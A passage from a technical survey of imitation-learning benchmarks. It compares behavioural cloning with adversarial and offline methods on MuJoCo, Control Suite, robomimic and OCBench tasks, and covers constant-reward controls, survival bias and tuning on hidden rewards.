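| Walker | 909 | 4,688 | 4,956 | 5,110 | 5,056 |
| HalfCheetah | 52 | 184 | 5,551 | 11,239 | 11,392 |
| Ant | 588 | 2,179 | 4,698 | 5,439 | 5,558 |

Arulkumaran and Lillrank call cloning a strong baseline when data are plentiful. With 25 demonstrations, it reaches 94% of GAIL's score on Hopper, 98% on Walker and 85% on Ant. With five, it is far behind on every task, even though five complete demonstrations hold about 5,000 pairs, 25 times as many as Ho and Ermon's four thinned demonstrations. Thinning exaggerated cloning's weakness, but it did not cause the gap when data are scarce.

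HalfCheetah is the exception at 25 demonstrations, where cloning scores only half as much as GAIL. Yet the cloned policy's 5,551 points are more than Spencer and colleagues' expert scored on the same task. Judging by GAIL's score, the D4RL expert runs more than twice as fast as theirs, so a cloned policy can fall well short of the D4RL expert and still outrun theirs. This case supports Spencer and colleagues' recommendation that all researchers share one expert or one fixed set of demonstrations, because a percentage of the expert's return means little unless the reader knows which expert it was.

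The scores in the table also depend on how the settings were chosen. For each method and amount of data, Arulkumaran and Lillrank used one configuration for all four robots, judging each candidate by its worst result among the four. They note that this can be a poor choice for an individual robot, so a researcher who tuned cloning for HalfCheetah alone might do better.

An earlier version under the same title, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about GAIL. It used a different simulator, PyBullet, and kept one step in 20 from recordings of a partly trained agent. Cloning beat GAIL on three of the four robots, including Hopper, where it scored 1,006 to GAIL's 13. Cloning did worse only on the two-legged Walker, where it scored 220 to GAIL's 281. That version recommended trying non-adversarial methods first.

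The later version replaced the reinforcement learning algorithm inside GAIL with one that reuses old practice data, added several newer improvements to GAIL, and switched to expert recordings. Because these changes were made together, the reversal can't be attributed to any one of them. But the gap between a method and the cloned baseline clearly depends on how both are engineered, and a method can lose to cloning because of the reinforcement learning algorithm it contains.

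### Starts that hardly vary

Even with fair tuning, the score does not show what the cloned policy has learned. Hopper starts each episode upright and at rest at a height of 1.25, and the simulator then adds a random amount of at most 0.005 to each position and speed. This changes the height by at most half a centimetre, if the unit is metres, and each joint angle by less than a third of a degree.

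In machine learning, testing on new examples usually guards against memorising, but in the Gym locomotion tasks a new episode almost repeats the recorded ones. A policy that reproduces the expert's first stride ends up where the expert did, and a steady gait then cycles through the same few postures. The policy may fail if it starts at a tilt, but the test will not reveal this.

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, found the same weakness in reinforcement learning. Very simple policies, some just weighted sums of the observations, matched the scores of neural networks on the Gym tasks. But the standard training and testing setup produced policies that could follow little more than one path. Training from varied starting states gave policies that recovered from large pushes. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), also on reinforcement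 learning, describes the default starting states as nearly deterministic. It reports that a narrow range of starting states makes a task quicker to learn and that the choice of starting states can strongly change the results.

Memorising helps cloning in particular, because cloning is known to do badly in situations that the demonstrations don't cover, and a fixed start keeps it away from many of them. Small errors can still build up, as Ho and Ermon's four-demonstration scores show, so a fixed start does not guarantee success. But a high score from a fixed start is no evidence that the policy can cope with anything new.

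### The DeepMind Control Suite

The Control Suite is a separate set of MuJoCo tasks, with some robots similar to Gym's. In *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021) chose it over Gym partly because its episodes start in widely varying positions. They trained experts on 13 of its tasks and recorded 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each for every task. That is a million pairs per task, about 800 times as many as in Ho and Ermon's 25 thinned demonstrations.

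The table compares cloning with a version of GAIL, an adversarial method, trained on the expert's observations but not its actions. This version includes a gradient penalty, which discourages the classifier's output from changing abruptly between similar inputs.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | Adversarial imitation with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher Easy | 975 | 970 | 916 |
| Walker Stand | 994 | 732 | 985 |
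| Walker Walk | 983 | 720 | 982 |
| Walker Run | 952 | 109 | 948 |
| Humanoid Stand | 906 | 781 | 856 |
| Humanoid Walk | 810 | 294 | 798 |
| Humanoid Run | 737 | 54 | 683 |

Jaegle and colleagues warn that the comparison is not strict. Cloning was given the expert's actions and the adversarial method was not, but only the adversarial method practised in the environment. A robot that practises from many starting positions learns to get up from each of them, whatever the recordings contain. Even with this practice, the adversarial method scored less than 5 on all three Humanoid tasks when it had neither the penalty nor another form of regularisation.

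Varied starts probably contribute to the results in the table, but the table does not isolate their effect. The positions differ most at the beginning of an episode, and if a robot needs 50 of its 1,000 time steps to reach a steady gait, those steps make up only 5% of the training data. A policy that predicts them badly can still have a low average loss, but it may then earn almost no reward in the other 950.

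Varied starts can't be the only cause, because cloning nearly matches the expert on Reacher Easy, which has them too. The difficulty of the movement also matters a great deal: the cloned Humanoid scores 781 when it has to stand and 54 when it has to run. Gym and the Control Suite differ in other ways as well, such as whether an episode ends when the robot falls. Isolating the effect of varied starts would require cloning the same expert on the same task twice, once with narrow starts and once with wide ones.

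The cloned policy may also have been weaker than it needed to be. Jaegle and colleagues gave it the same network design as the expert, so the expert should be realisable, and a million pairs is a lot of data. Cloning should do well here according to the theory for the easy regime, although that theory assumes unlimited data and fits continuous actions poorly. The paper describes careful tuning of its own method and of the adversarial one, but none for cloning. On Reacher Hard, a variant of cloning that guessed the expert's actions from the observations scored 940, while cloning from the true actions scored 892. True actions ought to be at least as useful as guesses, so better training could probably have raised the second score. The results therefore show that cloning can fail badly with 1,000 demonstrations, but not how well a tuned version would do.

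Observations in the Control Suite can also leak the reward. On Cheetah Run, the largest number in the observation is usually the robot's forward speed, which is almost identical to the hidden reward. Jaegle and colleagues point out that an agent could therefore score well by making all its observations as large as possible, without imitating anyone. They rescaled the observations to a common range so that speed would no longer stand out.

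### What a score on these tasks is evidence for

The Gym tasks give good evidence about how many demonstrations a method needs. Arulkumaran and Lillrank's results support the claim that GAIL can learn these gaits from five demonstrations, while cloning needs about 25 to come close on most robots. But GAIL also needs a million steps of practice, and the claim is incomplete without that fact. Those steps take some computing time in a simulator, but on a real robot they mean wear, supervision and falls, and recording 20 more demonstrations may well be easier.

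Beating cloning on only a few subsampled demonstrations is weak evidence for a new method, because the advantage may come from the restricted data. The advantage can be credited to the method only if it also beats a cloned policy trained to completion on whole demonstrations. Every expert in these experiments is a trained network that sees the same observations as the learner, so a good cloning score does not carry over to demonstrations by people.

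In their standard form, the tasks also do not support claims about generalisation or recovery from mistakes, whether the high scores come from cloning or its rivals. The tasks remain available in Gym's successor. *Gymnasium* (2024) lists eleven MuJoCo environments and describes them as frequent benchmarks for deep reinforcement learning. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the software, documents the same upright starting pose for Hopper and lists the size of the random variation as an adjustable setting. A researcher can therefore record demonstrations from the usual start, widen the variation for the test, and measure how much the cloned policy's score falls.

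## Hopper with a constant reward, where the score does not measure imitation

An agent can earn about a third of the expert's return on Hopper without seeing any demonstrations. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found this in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* while studying the adversarial method GAIL. They replaced its classifier with an untrained one that output 0.5 for every observation and action. GAIL's reward is −log D, where D is the estimated probability that the behaviour came from the learner, so every step earned log 2, or about 0.69. Reinforcement learning on this constant reward, which contains no information about the expert, still produced a return of around 1,000, higher than the cloned baseline's.

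That baseline was weak because Kostrikov and colleagues, like Ho and Ermon, kept only every 20th step of each demonstration. They note that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it has the complete recordings. Still, a return of 1,000 is substantial for an agent that learned nothing from demonstrations. Ho and Ermon's cloned policy needed 11 thinned demonstrations to reach that return, and Arulkumaran and Lillrank's needed between five and ten complete ones. *Learning Energy Networks with Generalized Fenchel-Young Losses* (2022) lists Hopper returns of 18 for random actions and 2,798 for an expert. On the usual scale, where random behaviour scores 0 and that expert scores 1, the agent with the constant reward scores 0.35.

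### Why a constant reward keeps the robot upright

A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, a rule known as early termination. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, for instance by multiplying the reward t steps ahead by 0.99^t. If the robot never falls, a constant reward of 0.69 is worth

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t \times 0.69 = \frac{0.69}{1-0.99} = 69$$

A robot that falls after 50 steps collects a reward of 27, and one that falls after 100 steps collects 44, so the agent learns to stay up.

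The hidden reward used to score the agent also rewards staying up, since each step earns one point plus the forward speed. A robot that stood still for all 1,000 steps would get a return of about 1,000, the same as one that hopped at 2.5 metres per second and fell after 286 steps.

Training the classifier doesn't remove the incentive to survive, because −log D is positive whenever D is below 1. If the classifier gives a 90% probability that a step came from the learner, the reward is 0.11 per step, which is worth about 11 to a robot that never falls and about 4 to one that falls after 50 steps. Kostrikov and colleagues conclude that GAIL's scores are hard to attribute to its learned reward, since reinforcement learning can often solve such a task with any reward that is always positive. On Hopper, though, survival accounts for only part of the score, because GAIL matched the expert while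 a learner given the constant reward reached a third of the expert's return.

Cloning gets no such help, because it uses no reward and never learns that a fall ends the episode. Part of its gap to GAIL on Hopper may therefore come from the termination rule rather than from how well either method uses the demonstrations.

### When the sign of the reward is wrong for the task

Some adversarial methods use log(1 − D) as the reward, which is always negative. With the classifier fixed at 0.5, each step gives a reward of −0.69. Staying up forever gives a return of −69, falling after 50 steps gives −27, and falling on the first step gives −0.69, so the agent does best by falling at once. Another version uses log(1 − D) − log D, which can be positive or negative. But early in training the classifier easily distinguishes the untrained policy from the expert, so most rewards are negative and agents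 often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

An always-positive reward causes the opposite problem in tasks that the agent should finish quickly. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert moves from position A to position B and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Suppose a learner goes back from B to A once before finishing. The move from A to B makes up half of the moves in both sets of recordings, so D is 1/2 and the reward is 0.69. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the learner's, so D is 1/3 and the reward is 1.10. The backward move never appears in the expert's recordings, so its reward is 0. With a discount of 0.99, the detour has a total reward of 2.44, which is higher than the 1.78 for the expert's direct route.

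The same thing happened with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block in as few steps as possible. People recorded 600 demonstrations with a virtual-reality headset, and the version with the always-positive reward completely failed to reproduce them.

### Absorbing states and fixed-length episodes

Both failures come from an unstated assumption that everything after an episode ends is worth zero. Zero is the worst possible outcome when all rewards are positive and the best when all are negative.

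Kostrikov and colleagues therefore use the classifier to set the reward for the end of an episode. They add an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. An extra input marks this state, and all its other inputs are zero. If the expert never falls, the state appears only in the learner's recordings, and the classifier gives it a low reward. If the expert's episodes end because the task is complete, the state also appears in the expert's recordings and receives a higher reward. If the classifier's output were fixed at 0.5, the agent would still receive 0.69 per step after a fall, so every policy would have a return of 69 and staying upright would bring no extra reward. With the absorbing state added, their method quickly learned the robot-arm tasks.

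A simpler solution is to stop ending episodes early. Jaegle and colleagues give this as a reason for choosing the DeepMind Control Suite, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps whether or not the robot falls, so a constant reward gives every policy the same total. Their adversarial method also used an always-positive reward, and on the suite's Hopper Hop task it scored 694, against 712 for the expert and 98 for cloning. The method could not have earned this score by surviving longer, so the result is better evidence of learning from the expert than GAIL's score on the Gym version. But fixed-length episodes slow training, because a fallen robot uses up the remaining steps.

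Unlike an absorbing state, which corrects only the method that uses it, a fixed episode length corrects the benchmark for every method. Even with a fixed length, the hidden score may still reward behaviour that needs no demonstration.

### Goals that the environment gives away

Removing the end-of-episode signal isn't always enough in Atari games. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 48 games without giving them the score or the end-of-episode signal. They removed the signal because a reward of 1 for each step alive is enough to get a high score in some games, such as *Breakout*. Each agent's reward was the error its network made in predicting features of the next screen. This curiosity reward draws the agent towards whatever it can't yet predict.

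The curious agents outscored random play in 70% of the games with one representation of the screen and 75% with another. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and each hit removes a brick and earns points. As bricks disappear, the remaining pattern gets more complicated and harder to predict, so a curious agent keeps hitting them. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so it also learns to avoid losing. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at designing games so that exploring leads to progress.

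These figures don't fully support the remark by Shah and colleagues that such agents tend to reach high scores, since an agent can beat random play and still score low. In some games, though, curious agents came close to agents trained on the score. In *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, they can do worse than random play. How well an agent can score without being trained on the score has to be measured separately for each game.

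The observations can also reveal the goal, as Jaegle and colleagues found on the Control Suite's Cheetah Run, where the robot's forward speed corresponds almost perfectly to the hidden reward. Even with fixed-length episodes, an agent that copied only the expert's speed would score well.

### Preference benchmarks with an uninformative reward

Methods that learn from pairwise comparisons face the same problem, because researchers often test them on tasks with a hidden reward. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, checked which tasks need a learned reward. In 17 D4RL datasets, they replaced every recorded reward with either zero or the dataset's average reward. They then trained policies by offline reinforcement learning and averaged the results over three runs.

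They summarise the loss from an uninformative reward as

$$\frac{\max(G - B,\ 0)}{G - W}$$

where G is the return after training on the true reward. B and W are the best and worst of three other returns, which come from training on the average reward, training on zero and acting at random. A value near 0% means that a good policy doesn't require the true reward. The table gives six of the 17 datasets. "Medium" recordings of a robot come from a partly trained agent, and Flow Merge is a traffic simulation.

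| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random actions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |
| Hopper, expert | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 | 2.5% |
| Flow Merge, random | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 | 58% |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 | 87% |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 | 86% |

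Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20%, and only five of the 17 datasets met it. These were Flow Merge, the two mazes, HalfCheetah with random recordings, and one of three tasks in a simulated kitchen. The kitchen result is doubtful, because the rounded return is 0.3 both with the true reward and with a reward of zero.

The algorithm behind these scores, advantage-weighted regression, explains much of the pattern. It trains on recorded actions as cloning does, but gives each action a weight of

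$$e^{(R - V)/\beta}$$

where R is the return that followed the action, V is the average return from that state, and β sets how strongly the weights differ. If all rewards are zero, R and V are zero and every weight is 1. The loss is then exactly the cloning loss, so the zero-reward column gives the scores of a cloned policy.

A positive constant reward adds information if some recordings end early. Suppose the reward is 1 per step, β is 100, and two recorded actions from the same state are followed by 300 and 100 more steps. The average return is 200, so the weights are 2.72 and 0.37, and the policy learns mostly from the recording in which the robot survived longer. The table fits this explanation. On Hopper, where falls end the recordings, using the average reward scores 229 points higher than using a reward of zero. On HalfCheetah, where every episode has the same length, the two scores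 are within about 2% of each other.

Shin and colleagues also conclude that datasets with only expert recordings need no learned reward, but their Hopper figures support this poorly. Training on the expert recordings with the true reward gave a score of 572, far below the 3,272 that Arulkumaran and Lillrank's cloned policy reached with 25 demonstrations. An algorithm that fails to learn from good data will also show no loss when the reward is removed.

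The preference results look very different when compared with those from uninformative rewards. Shin and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons by a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true return. They scaled the results so that random actions score 0 and training on the true reward scores 100. On the medium Hopper recordings, their method scored 94, the zero reward 83 and the average reward 104, so the comparisons added little to cloning and did worse than a constant reward. In the small maze, their method also scored 94 but the average reward scored only 13, so the agent clearly learned something from the comparisons. In the medium maze, six people replaced the simulated judge, and the resulting policy scored 123, close to the 135 from the true reward.

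### Why offline learning can succeed with the wrong reward

Some offline algorithms do better than cloning even when the reward is misleading. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on datasets from D4RL and from Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks. They replaced the true reward with zero, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with its negative. On several Hopper and Walker datasets, the two most pessimistic algorithms generally still produced good policies, sometimes better than those trained on the true reward.

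Pessimism here means assigning a low value to actions that might lead outside the recordings. A pessimistic agent learns behaviour that it can continue for a long time without leaving familiar states, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. On Hopper, a recording stops when the robot falls. When Li and colleagues trained on wrong rewards, they removed the markers for these endings, so the data ran out at a fall. The agent therefore avoided falling, even when the reward penalised good hopping. Cloning does not account for what happens after each action, so a cloned policy also copies actions that led to a fall some steps later.

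The instinct helps only if long recordings are also good ones. In the medium Hopper dataset, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length. HalfCheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, and agents trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning. Agents trained with wrong rewards also did worse than those trained with the true reward on Hopper and Walker recordings that mixed many policies. The reward mattered more with this varied data because an agent could stay within the data in several ways, some of them bad.

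The choice of algorithm matters too. With wrong rewards, CQL, a popular algorithm, failed almost completely on every Walker dataset. On 15 Meta-World tasks with new goals, the two pessimistic algorithms trained with wrong rewards generally matched or beat cloning. But cloning often beat offline reinforcement learning with the true reward, which a comparison without cloning would have missed.

Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine control. To measure how much a dataset helps an agent that ignores the reward, they propose dividing the best achievable return by the gap between that return and the worst result from the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst wrong-reward result is 90, the measure is 10. If the worst result is 20, the measure is 1.25, and the reward matters much more.

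Benchmark designers can also choose several goals that the environment can't all favour at once. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random episodes of a cart with a swinging pole, all 200 steps long. They used comparisons from these same recordings to train one policy to balance the pole, another to spin it clockwise and a third to spin it anticlockwise. The third policy spun the pole anticlockwise for 190 steps on average, compared with 72 in the recordings. No constant reward could produce both directions of spin. Similarly, Shah and colleagues chose Minecraft for BASALT because people pursue many different goals in it.

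### Tuning on the reward that nobody is supposed to have

Researchers may use the hidden reward to choose a method's settings, such as the learning rate or network size, even if the method never trains on that reward. A user with a real imitation problem can't do this because they don't have a known reward. If they did, they could use ordinary reinforcement learning.

Using reward to tune imitation learning methods is common. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) chose its algorithms' settings by the highest average reward in ten test episodes. *SynIL* (2026) set one constant by hand to give the highest correlation with the true reward. Arulkumaran and Lillrank tuned all methods equally, but they also relied on returns.

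Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, measured what happens when settings are chosen without the reward. They tested cloning, adversarial imitation and PWIL, which rewards the learner for staying close to the demonstrations. They used five Gym robots and four tasks for a simulated hand, such as opening a door and hammering a nail. For each method and task, they trained 500 agents from 100 combinations of settings. They then simulated a researcher who tries 25 combinations and keeps the best, judged either by the true return or by a substitute that a real user could compute.

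When policies were selected by their true return, all three methods, including cloning, matched or beat the expert on almost every task. On the pen-turning task, the selected cloned policies did significantly better than the expert. Hussenot and colleagues regard this as an artefact of the selection. Choosing the best of many noisy results inflates the score. For example, if 25 hyperparameter combinations are equally good and their measured returns scatter around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100, the highest will average about 1,200.

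The best substitute for the true return measured how far the states the policy visited would have to move to match those in the demonstrations. Using this measure to choose both the method and its settings produced policies that performed about as well as the demonstrator. Prediction error on the demonstrated actions was a worse guide. On the hand tasks, all three methods had much lower returns when the substitutes were used instead of the true return. Hussenot and colleagues warn that the usual practice can significantly overestimate a method's performance.

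For cloning, the better substitute requires running each candidate policy. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) proposes a score meant to avoid these runs when choosing among versions of a policy saved during training. The score ignores small differences from the demonstrated action, with a threshold that depends on how much successful recordings differ in similar states. A larger difference lowers the score for that step, and each step's score is multiplied by all the earlier ones, so the penalty carries forward. If four steps score 1, 1, 0.5 and 1, the running products are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.75. If the bad step comes first, the average is 0.5. Early mistakes are penalised more because they make the rest of the recording less relevant.

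On eight simulated manipulation tasks, this score correlated at 0.83 with actual success. The correlation was 0.52 for the held-out training loss, with a very wide margin of error, and −0.22 for the squared distance between predicted and demonstrated actions. Allshire and colleagues had found that action distance predicted success better than the loss did, so neither measure is a safe way to tune a cloned baseline.

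### Three controls to run before crediting a method

These results suggest running three controls on any benchmark with a hidden reward.

- **A random policy** gives the score that requires no learning.
- **A constant reward**, with the method's own learning algorithm and the same rules for ending an episode, gives the score that the environment supplies. It is worth trying a positive and a negative constant, and for offline methods also random and negated rewards.
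- **A cloned policy**, trained to completion on whole recordings, gives the score that the demonstrations supply without practice.

An imitation method has to beat the best of three controls, which are random actions, cloning and a constant reward. With Ho and Ermon's four thinned demonstrations on Hopper, random actions score about 18, cloning scores 51, and a constant reward scores around 1,000 if Kostrikov and colleagues' figure carries over to this setup. GAIL scored 3,614, so it leads the best control by about 2,600 points, compared with 3,563 over cloning alone. With 25 demonstrations, cloning is the best control at 3,384, which is within 200 points of the expert, so a better method has almost no room to show an advantage.

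A constant reward won't expose every way an environment can leak the goal. When episodes have a fixed length, a constant reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one behaviour over another, but the game or the observations may still reveal the goal. An agent driven by curiosity can test for this in a video game, and an agent that maximises its raw observations can test for it on a task like Cheetah Run. Tuning needs a separate check, because choosing settings by the hidden reward can inflate the scores of the method and the cloned policy by different amounts. In *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation*, several other settings worked about as well for the cloning-based methods as the chosen ones, so these methods probably gained little from tuning. A rival that is more sensitive to its settings would gain more, which could account for its lead over cloning.

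## Robomimic and OCBench, where the demonstrations look human

The experts on the Gym tasks are trained networks that choose every action from the current observation, and the cloned policy sees the same observation. A person steering a robot arm also acts on things that the recording leaves out, such as what they plan to do next and how long they have waited. Two robot-arm benchmarks test how well cloning works on demonstrations like these. Robomimic, from 2021, contains recordings of people. OCBench, from October 2026, uses programs that imitate how people move, which allows experiments that would otherwise need far too many human recordings.

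### How people differ from trained agents

*Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) describes human demonstrations as narrow, varied in strategy and dependent on the past. People keep to sensible paths, whereas the makers of synthetic datasets often add random noise that spreads the recordings out. People also grasp the same object from different sides. Each movement continues a plan already under way, so the current observation doesn't fully determine the next action.

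Lazzati and colleagues found a clear case of this in LIBERO, a collection of 130 simulated robot-arm tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. In one task, a person has to open a drawer. When the gripper reaches the handle, the person stops for several steps, perhaps to secure the grip, and then pulls. The scene hardly changes during the pause.

Suppose the person always waits ten steps and pulls on the eleventh. All eleven steps look the same, so a policy that sees only the current image and fits the data perfectly pulls with a probability of 1/11 at each step. It has a 38% chance of pulling within the first five steps, possibly before it has a firm grip, and a 15% chance of still waiting after 20. A policy that acts on an image from ten or more steps earlier, when the arm was still approaching, can time the pull correctly. On a held-out recording of the task, the two kinds of policy had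 similar prediction errors except around the pause, where the error was much higher for the policy that saw only the current image.

The pattern holds across 90 LIBERO tasks, where Lazzati and colleagues could best predict a person's action from the observation ten steps earlier. If people had acted on the current observation alone, an older one couldn't have contained more information about the action.

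### Robomimic

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced robomimic because earlier datasets came mostly from programs rather than people. It has five simulated tasks. In Lift, the arm picks up a cube, and in Can, it moves a drink can to another bin. In Square, it fits a square nut over a rod. In Transport, two arms pass a hammer from one to the other. In Tool Hang, the hardest task, the arm assembles a frame and hangs a wrench on it.

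The recordings came from three sources. A skilled operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task by remote control, with a second operator for Transport. Six people of mixed ability recorded another 300 of each task except Tool Hang. For Lift and Can, Mandlekar and colleagues also trained an agent by reinforcement learning and recorded 300 episodes from each of several stages of training. The agent couldn't learn the other three tasks, even after substantial tuning.

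The table gives success rates in per cent for policies that received the exact positions of the objects. "With memory" means the cloned policy used a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. BCQ and CQL are offline reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Task and source | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, machine | 65 | 71 | 91 | 64 |
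| Can, machine | 65 | 69 | 75 | 1 |
| Can, skilled | 95 | 100 | 89 | 38 |
| Square, skilled | 79 | 84 | 50 | 5 |
| Transport, skilled | 17 | 71 | 7 | 0 |
| Tool Hang, skilled | 29 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Can, six people | 86 | 100 | 63 | 22 |
| Square, six people | 53 | 78 | 14 | 1 |
| Transport, six people | 11 | 65 | 3 | 0 |

BCQ beat both forms of cloning on machine recordings but lost to both on every task in the table when the recordings came from humans. A researcher who had tested only on machine data would have chosen the wrong method for human data.

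Offline reinforcement learning, which uses the recorded rewards, should outperform cloning when some demonstrations are bad. Mandlekar and colleagues tested this on the Can task by having one operator record a success and a failure from each of 100 starting positions. In the failures, the can landed outside the bin. Cloning, which did not use rewards to distinguish successes from failures, succeeded in 64% of episodes, or 70% with memory. The offline reinforcement learning methods BCQ and CQL succeeded in 45% and 6%, respectively.

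Memory helped most on Transport, the two-armed task, and with demonstrations from several people. It also made the policy less sensitive to bad demonstrations. On Square, adding 100 demonstrations from the two least experienced operators to 100 from the two best reduced plain cloning's success rate from 59% to 47%, but raised that of cloning with memory from 66% to 73%. On Tool Hang, memory lowered success when the policies saw exact positions, but raised it from 20% to 67% when they saw camera images instead.

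### Choosing a policy by its validation loss

Training produces many versions of a policy, and a researcher has to pick one. Machine learning researchers usually pick the version with the lowest validation loss, which is the loss on held-out data. Mandlekar and colleagues compared this choice with the version that succeeded most often in the simulator. Picking the version with the lowest validation loss, or the last version, reduced success by 10% to 100%. A summary by the Stanford AI Lab gives a range of 50% to 100% for the lowest validation loss alone. By that second range, a training run that could have produced a policy with 80% success would yield one with 40% or less.

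Part of this drop comes from how robomimic measured the best version. Mandlekar and colleagues tested each policy of the kind in the table 40 times during training, with 50 episodes each time, and reported the highest result. If all 40 versions had a true success rate of 80%, the highest measurement would still average about 91%. This can't explain a drop of 50% or more, but it makes robomimic's scores somewhat too high for every method. The scores also depend on testing every version, which is rarely practical on a real robot. For their own real robot, Mandlekar and colleagues used the last version, which succeeded in 97% of trials on Lift, 73% on Can and 3% on Tool Hang.

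Not all researchers followed the warning. Hugging Face's *Is using a validation set useful for end-to-end learning in robotics?* points out that the developers of ACT, an influential action-chunking method, chose the policy with the lowest validation loss. Ho and Ermon had used a similar rule to decide when to stop training their cloned baseline.

### How OCBench imitates people

Robomimic has 200 or 300 demonstrations per task, so any weakness of a cloned policy could be due to a shortage of data. OCBench is meant to test whether it is. Its scripts run on a graphics processor and generate up to 200,000 demonstration steps per second. This speed lets Park and Levine collect 25,000 new episodes for every 100,000 training steps and discard the old ones, so the policy can't memorise its data.

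The scripts choose random points for each phase of a task, such as grasping and lifting, and join them with smooth curves. They vary the grasping angle, the speed and the order of the steps, and occasionally include a mistake and a recovery from it. The 28 tasks include stacking blocks, solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with tightly fitting disks, and opening locked drawers and windows. Some last up to 7,000 steps.

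Park and Levine compared the scripts with older sources of synthetic data. On robomimic's machine recordings and on OGBench, an earlier benchmark with scripted demonstrations, single-step policies did nearly as well as policies with action chunks, and small networks were sufficient. On OCBench, single-step policies fell further behind and small networks were not sufficient, which is closer to the pattern in human data. Park and Levine caution that the scripts don't perfectly mimic people and that robotics research should ultimately use real robots and real data. A result on OCBench is therefore the strongest evidence about human demonstrations when a study of human recordings has found the same thing.

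Most of the cloned policies in OCBench use flow matching, a method that builds an action out of random noise. For a recorded action a, training draws a noise value z and a time t between 0 and 1, and computes a point between the two:

$$x_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,z$$

The network takes this point, the time and the observation as input, and learns to predict the velocity a − z, which leads from the noise to the action. If the recorded joint movement is 0.4, the noise −0.6 and the time 0.5, the point is −0.1 and the correct velocity is 1.0. To act, the policy draws new noise and follows the predicted velocities in small steps until t reaches 1. The flow loss is the squared error of the predicted velocity, whereas the action distance compares the finished action with the recorded one.

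### Success rises while the validation loss gets worse

Park and Levine trained policies on 30,000 recordings of a task with two blocks and on 10,000 recordings of a task with a drawer, a window and a block. In both cases the flow loss on held-out recordings reached a minimum and then kept rising, the usual sign of overfitting, but success generally didn't fall. Success was well below its final level when this loss was lowest, so stopping there would have produced a much weaker baseline.

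More data could even make policies worse. Policies trained on 50,000 recordings of a one-block task did worse than those trained on 10,000, and policies trained on 30,000 recordings of the drawer task did worse than those trained on 10,000. The differences were small but statistically significant across four independently drawn datasets of each size.

An earlier driving study, *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019), had found a larger effect. The study trained cloned drivers in a simulator on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of recordings, and those trained on 10 hours did best in most tests. With more data, more episodes failed because the car stood still and the driver never applied the throttle, an instance of the copycat problem. Codevilla and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which routine driving accumulates faster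 than rare events.

That can't be the reason in OCBench, where the small and large datasets come from the same script with the same settings. The driving result also has weaknesses. The demonstrator was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian, which the learner did not. Codevilla and colleagues also stopped training once the validation error had risen three times in a row. If that rule is as unreliable for driving as it is for robot arms, it may have stopped some policies further from their best than others. Chance also played a large part, since changing only the random seed could change success in dense traffic by up to 42%.

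Park and Levine examine three explanations for their result. One is that the flow loss might be the wrong measure, given that Allshire and colleagues had found action distance to be a better guide. Action distance did follow success more closely in OCBench, but it levelled off after 200,000 training steps while success kept rising, and it didn't explain why more data made results worse. Another is that the networks might have been too small for the larger datasets, but networks four times the size, with 540 million parameters, showed the same reversal.

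The remaining idea is that an overfitted policy closely follows the most similar recording, which keeps it near situations it knows and gives its errors less chance to compound. A policy that blends many recordings may fit the average better and still drift into situations none of them cover. Park and Levine have only indirect evidence for this and leave the question open, particularly whether it explains why more data hurts.

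### Why single-step policies fail

On two OCBench tasks, moving one block and moving one disk of the Tower of Hanoi, single-step policies failed almost completely, while policies with chunks of 25 steps did well. This is surprising because chunking should have been a handicap, since the robot can't react until it has finished the chunk. Both kinds of policy had an unlimited stream of fresh data, so neither overfitting nor a shortage of recordings can explain the failure.

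Lazzati and colleagues had measured the same gap on human recordings. They also tested delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an older observation. With a delay of five steps, the robot at step 30 carries out the sixth action of the chunk predicted from step 25. A randomly delayed policy draws a new delay at every step. The table gives the success rate in per cent with the best chunk length or delay for each row. LIBERO-90 and LIBERO-10 are groups of 90 and 10 tasks, and the robomimic recordings come from skilled operators.

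| Tasks | Single-step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 69 | 89 | 94 | 94 |
| LIBERO-10 | 20 | 89 | 87 | 89 |
| Robomimic Can | 84 | 97 | 94 | 97 |
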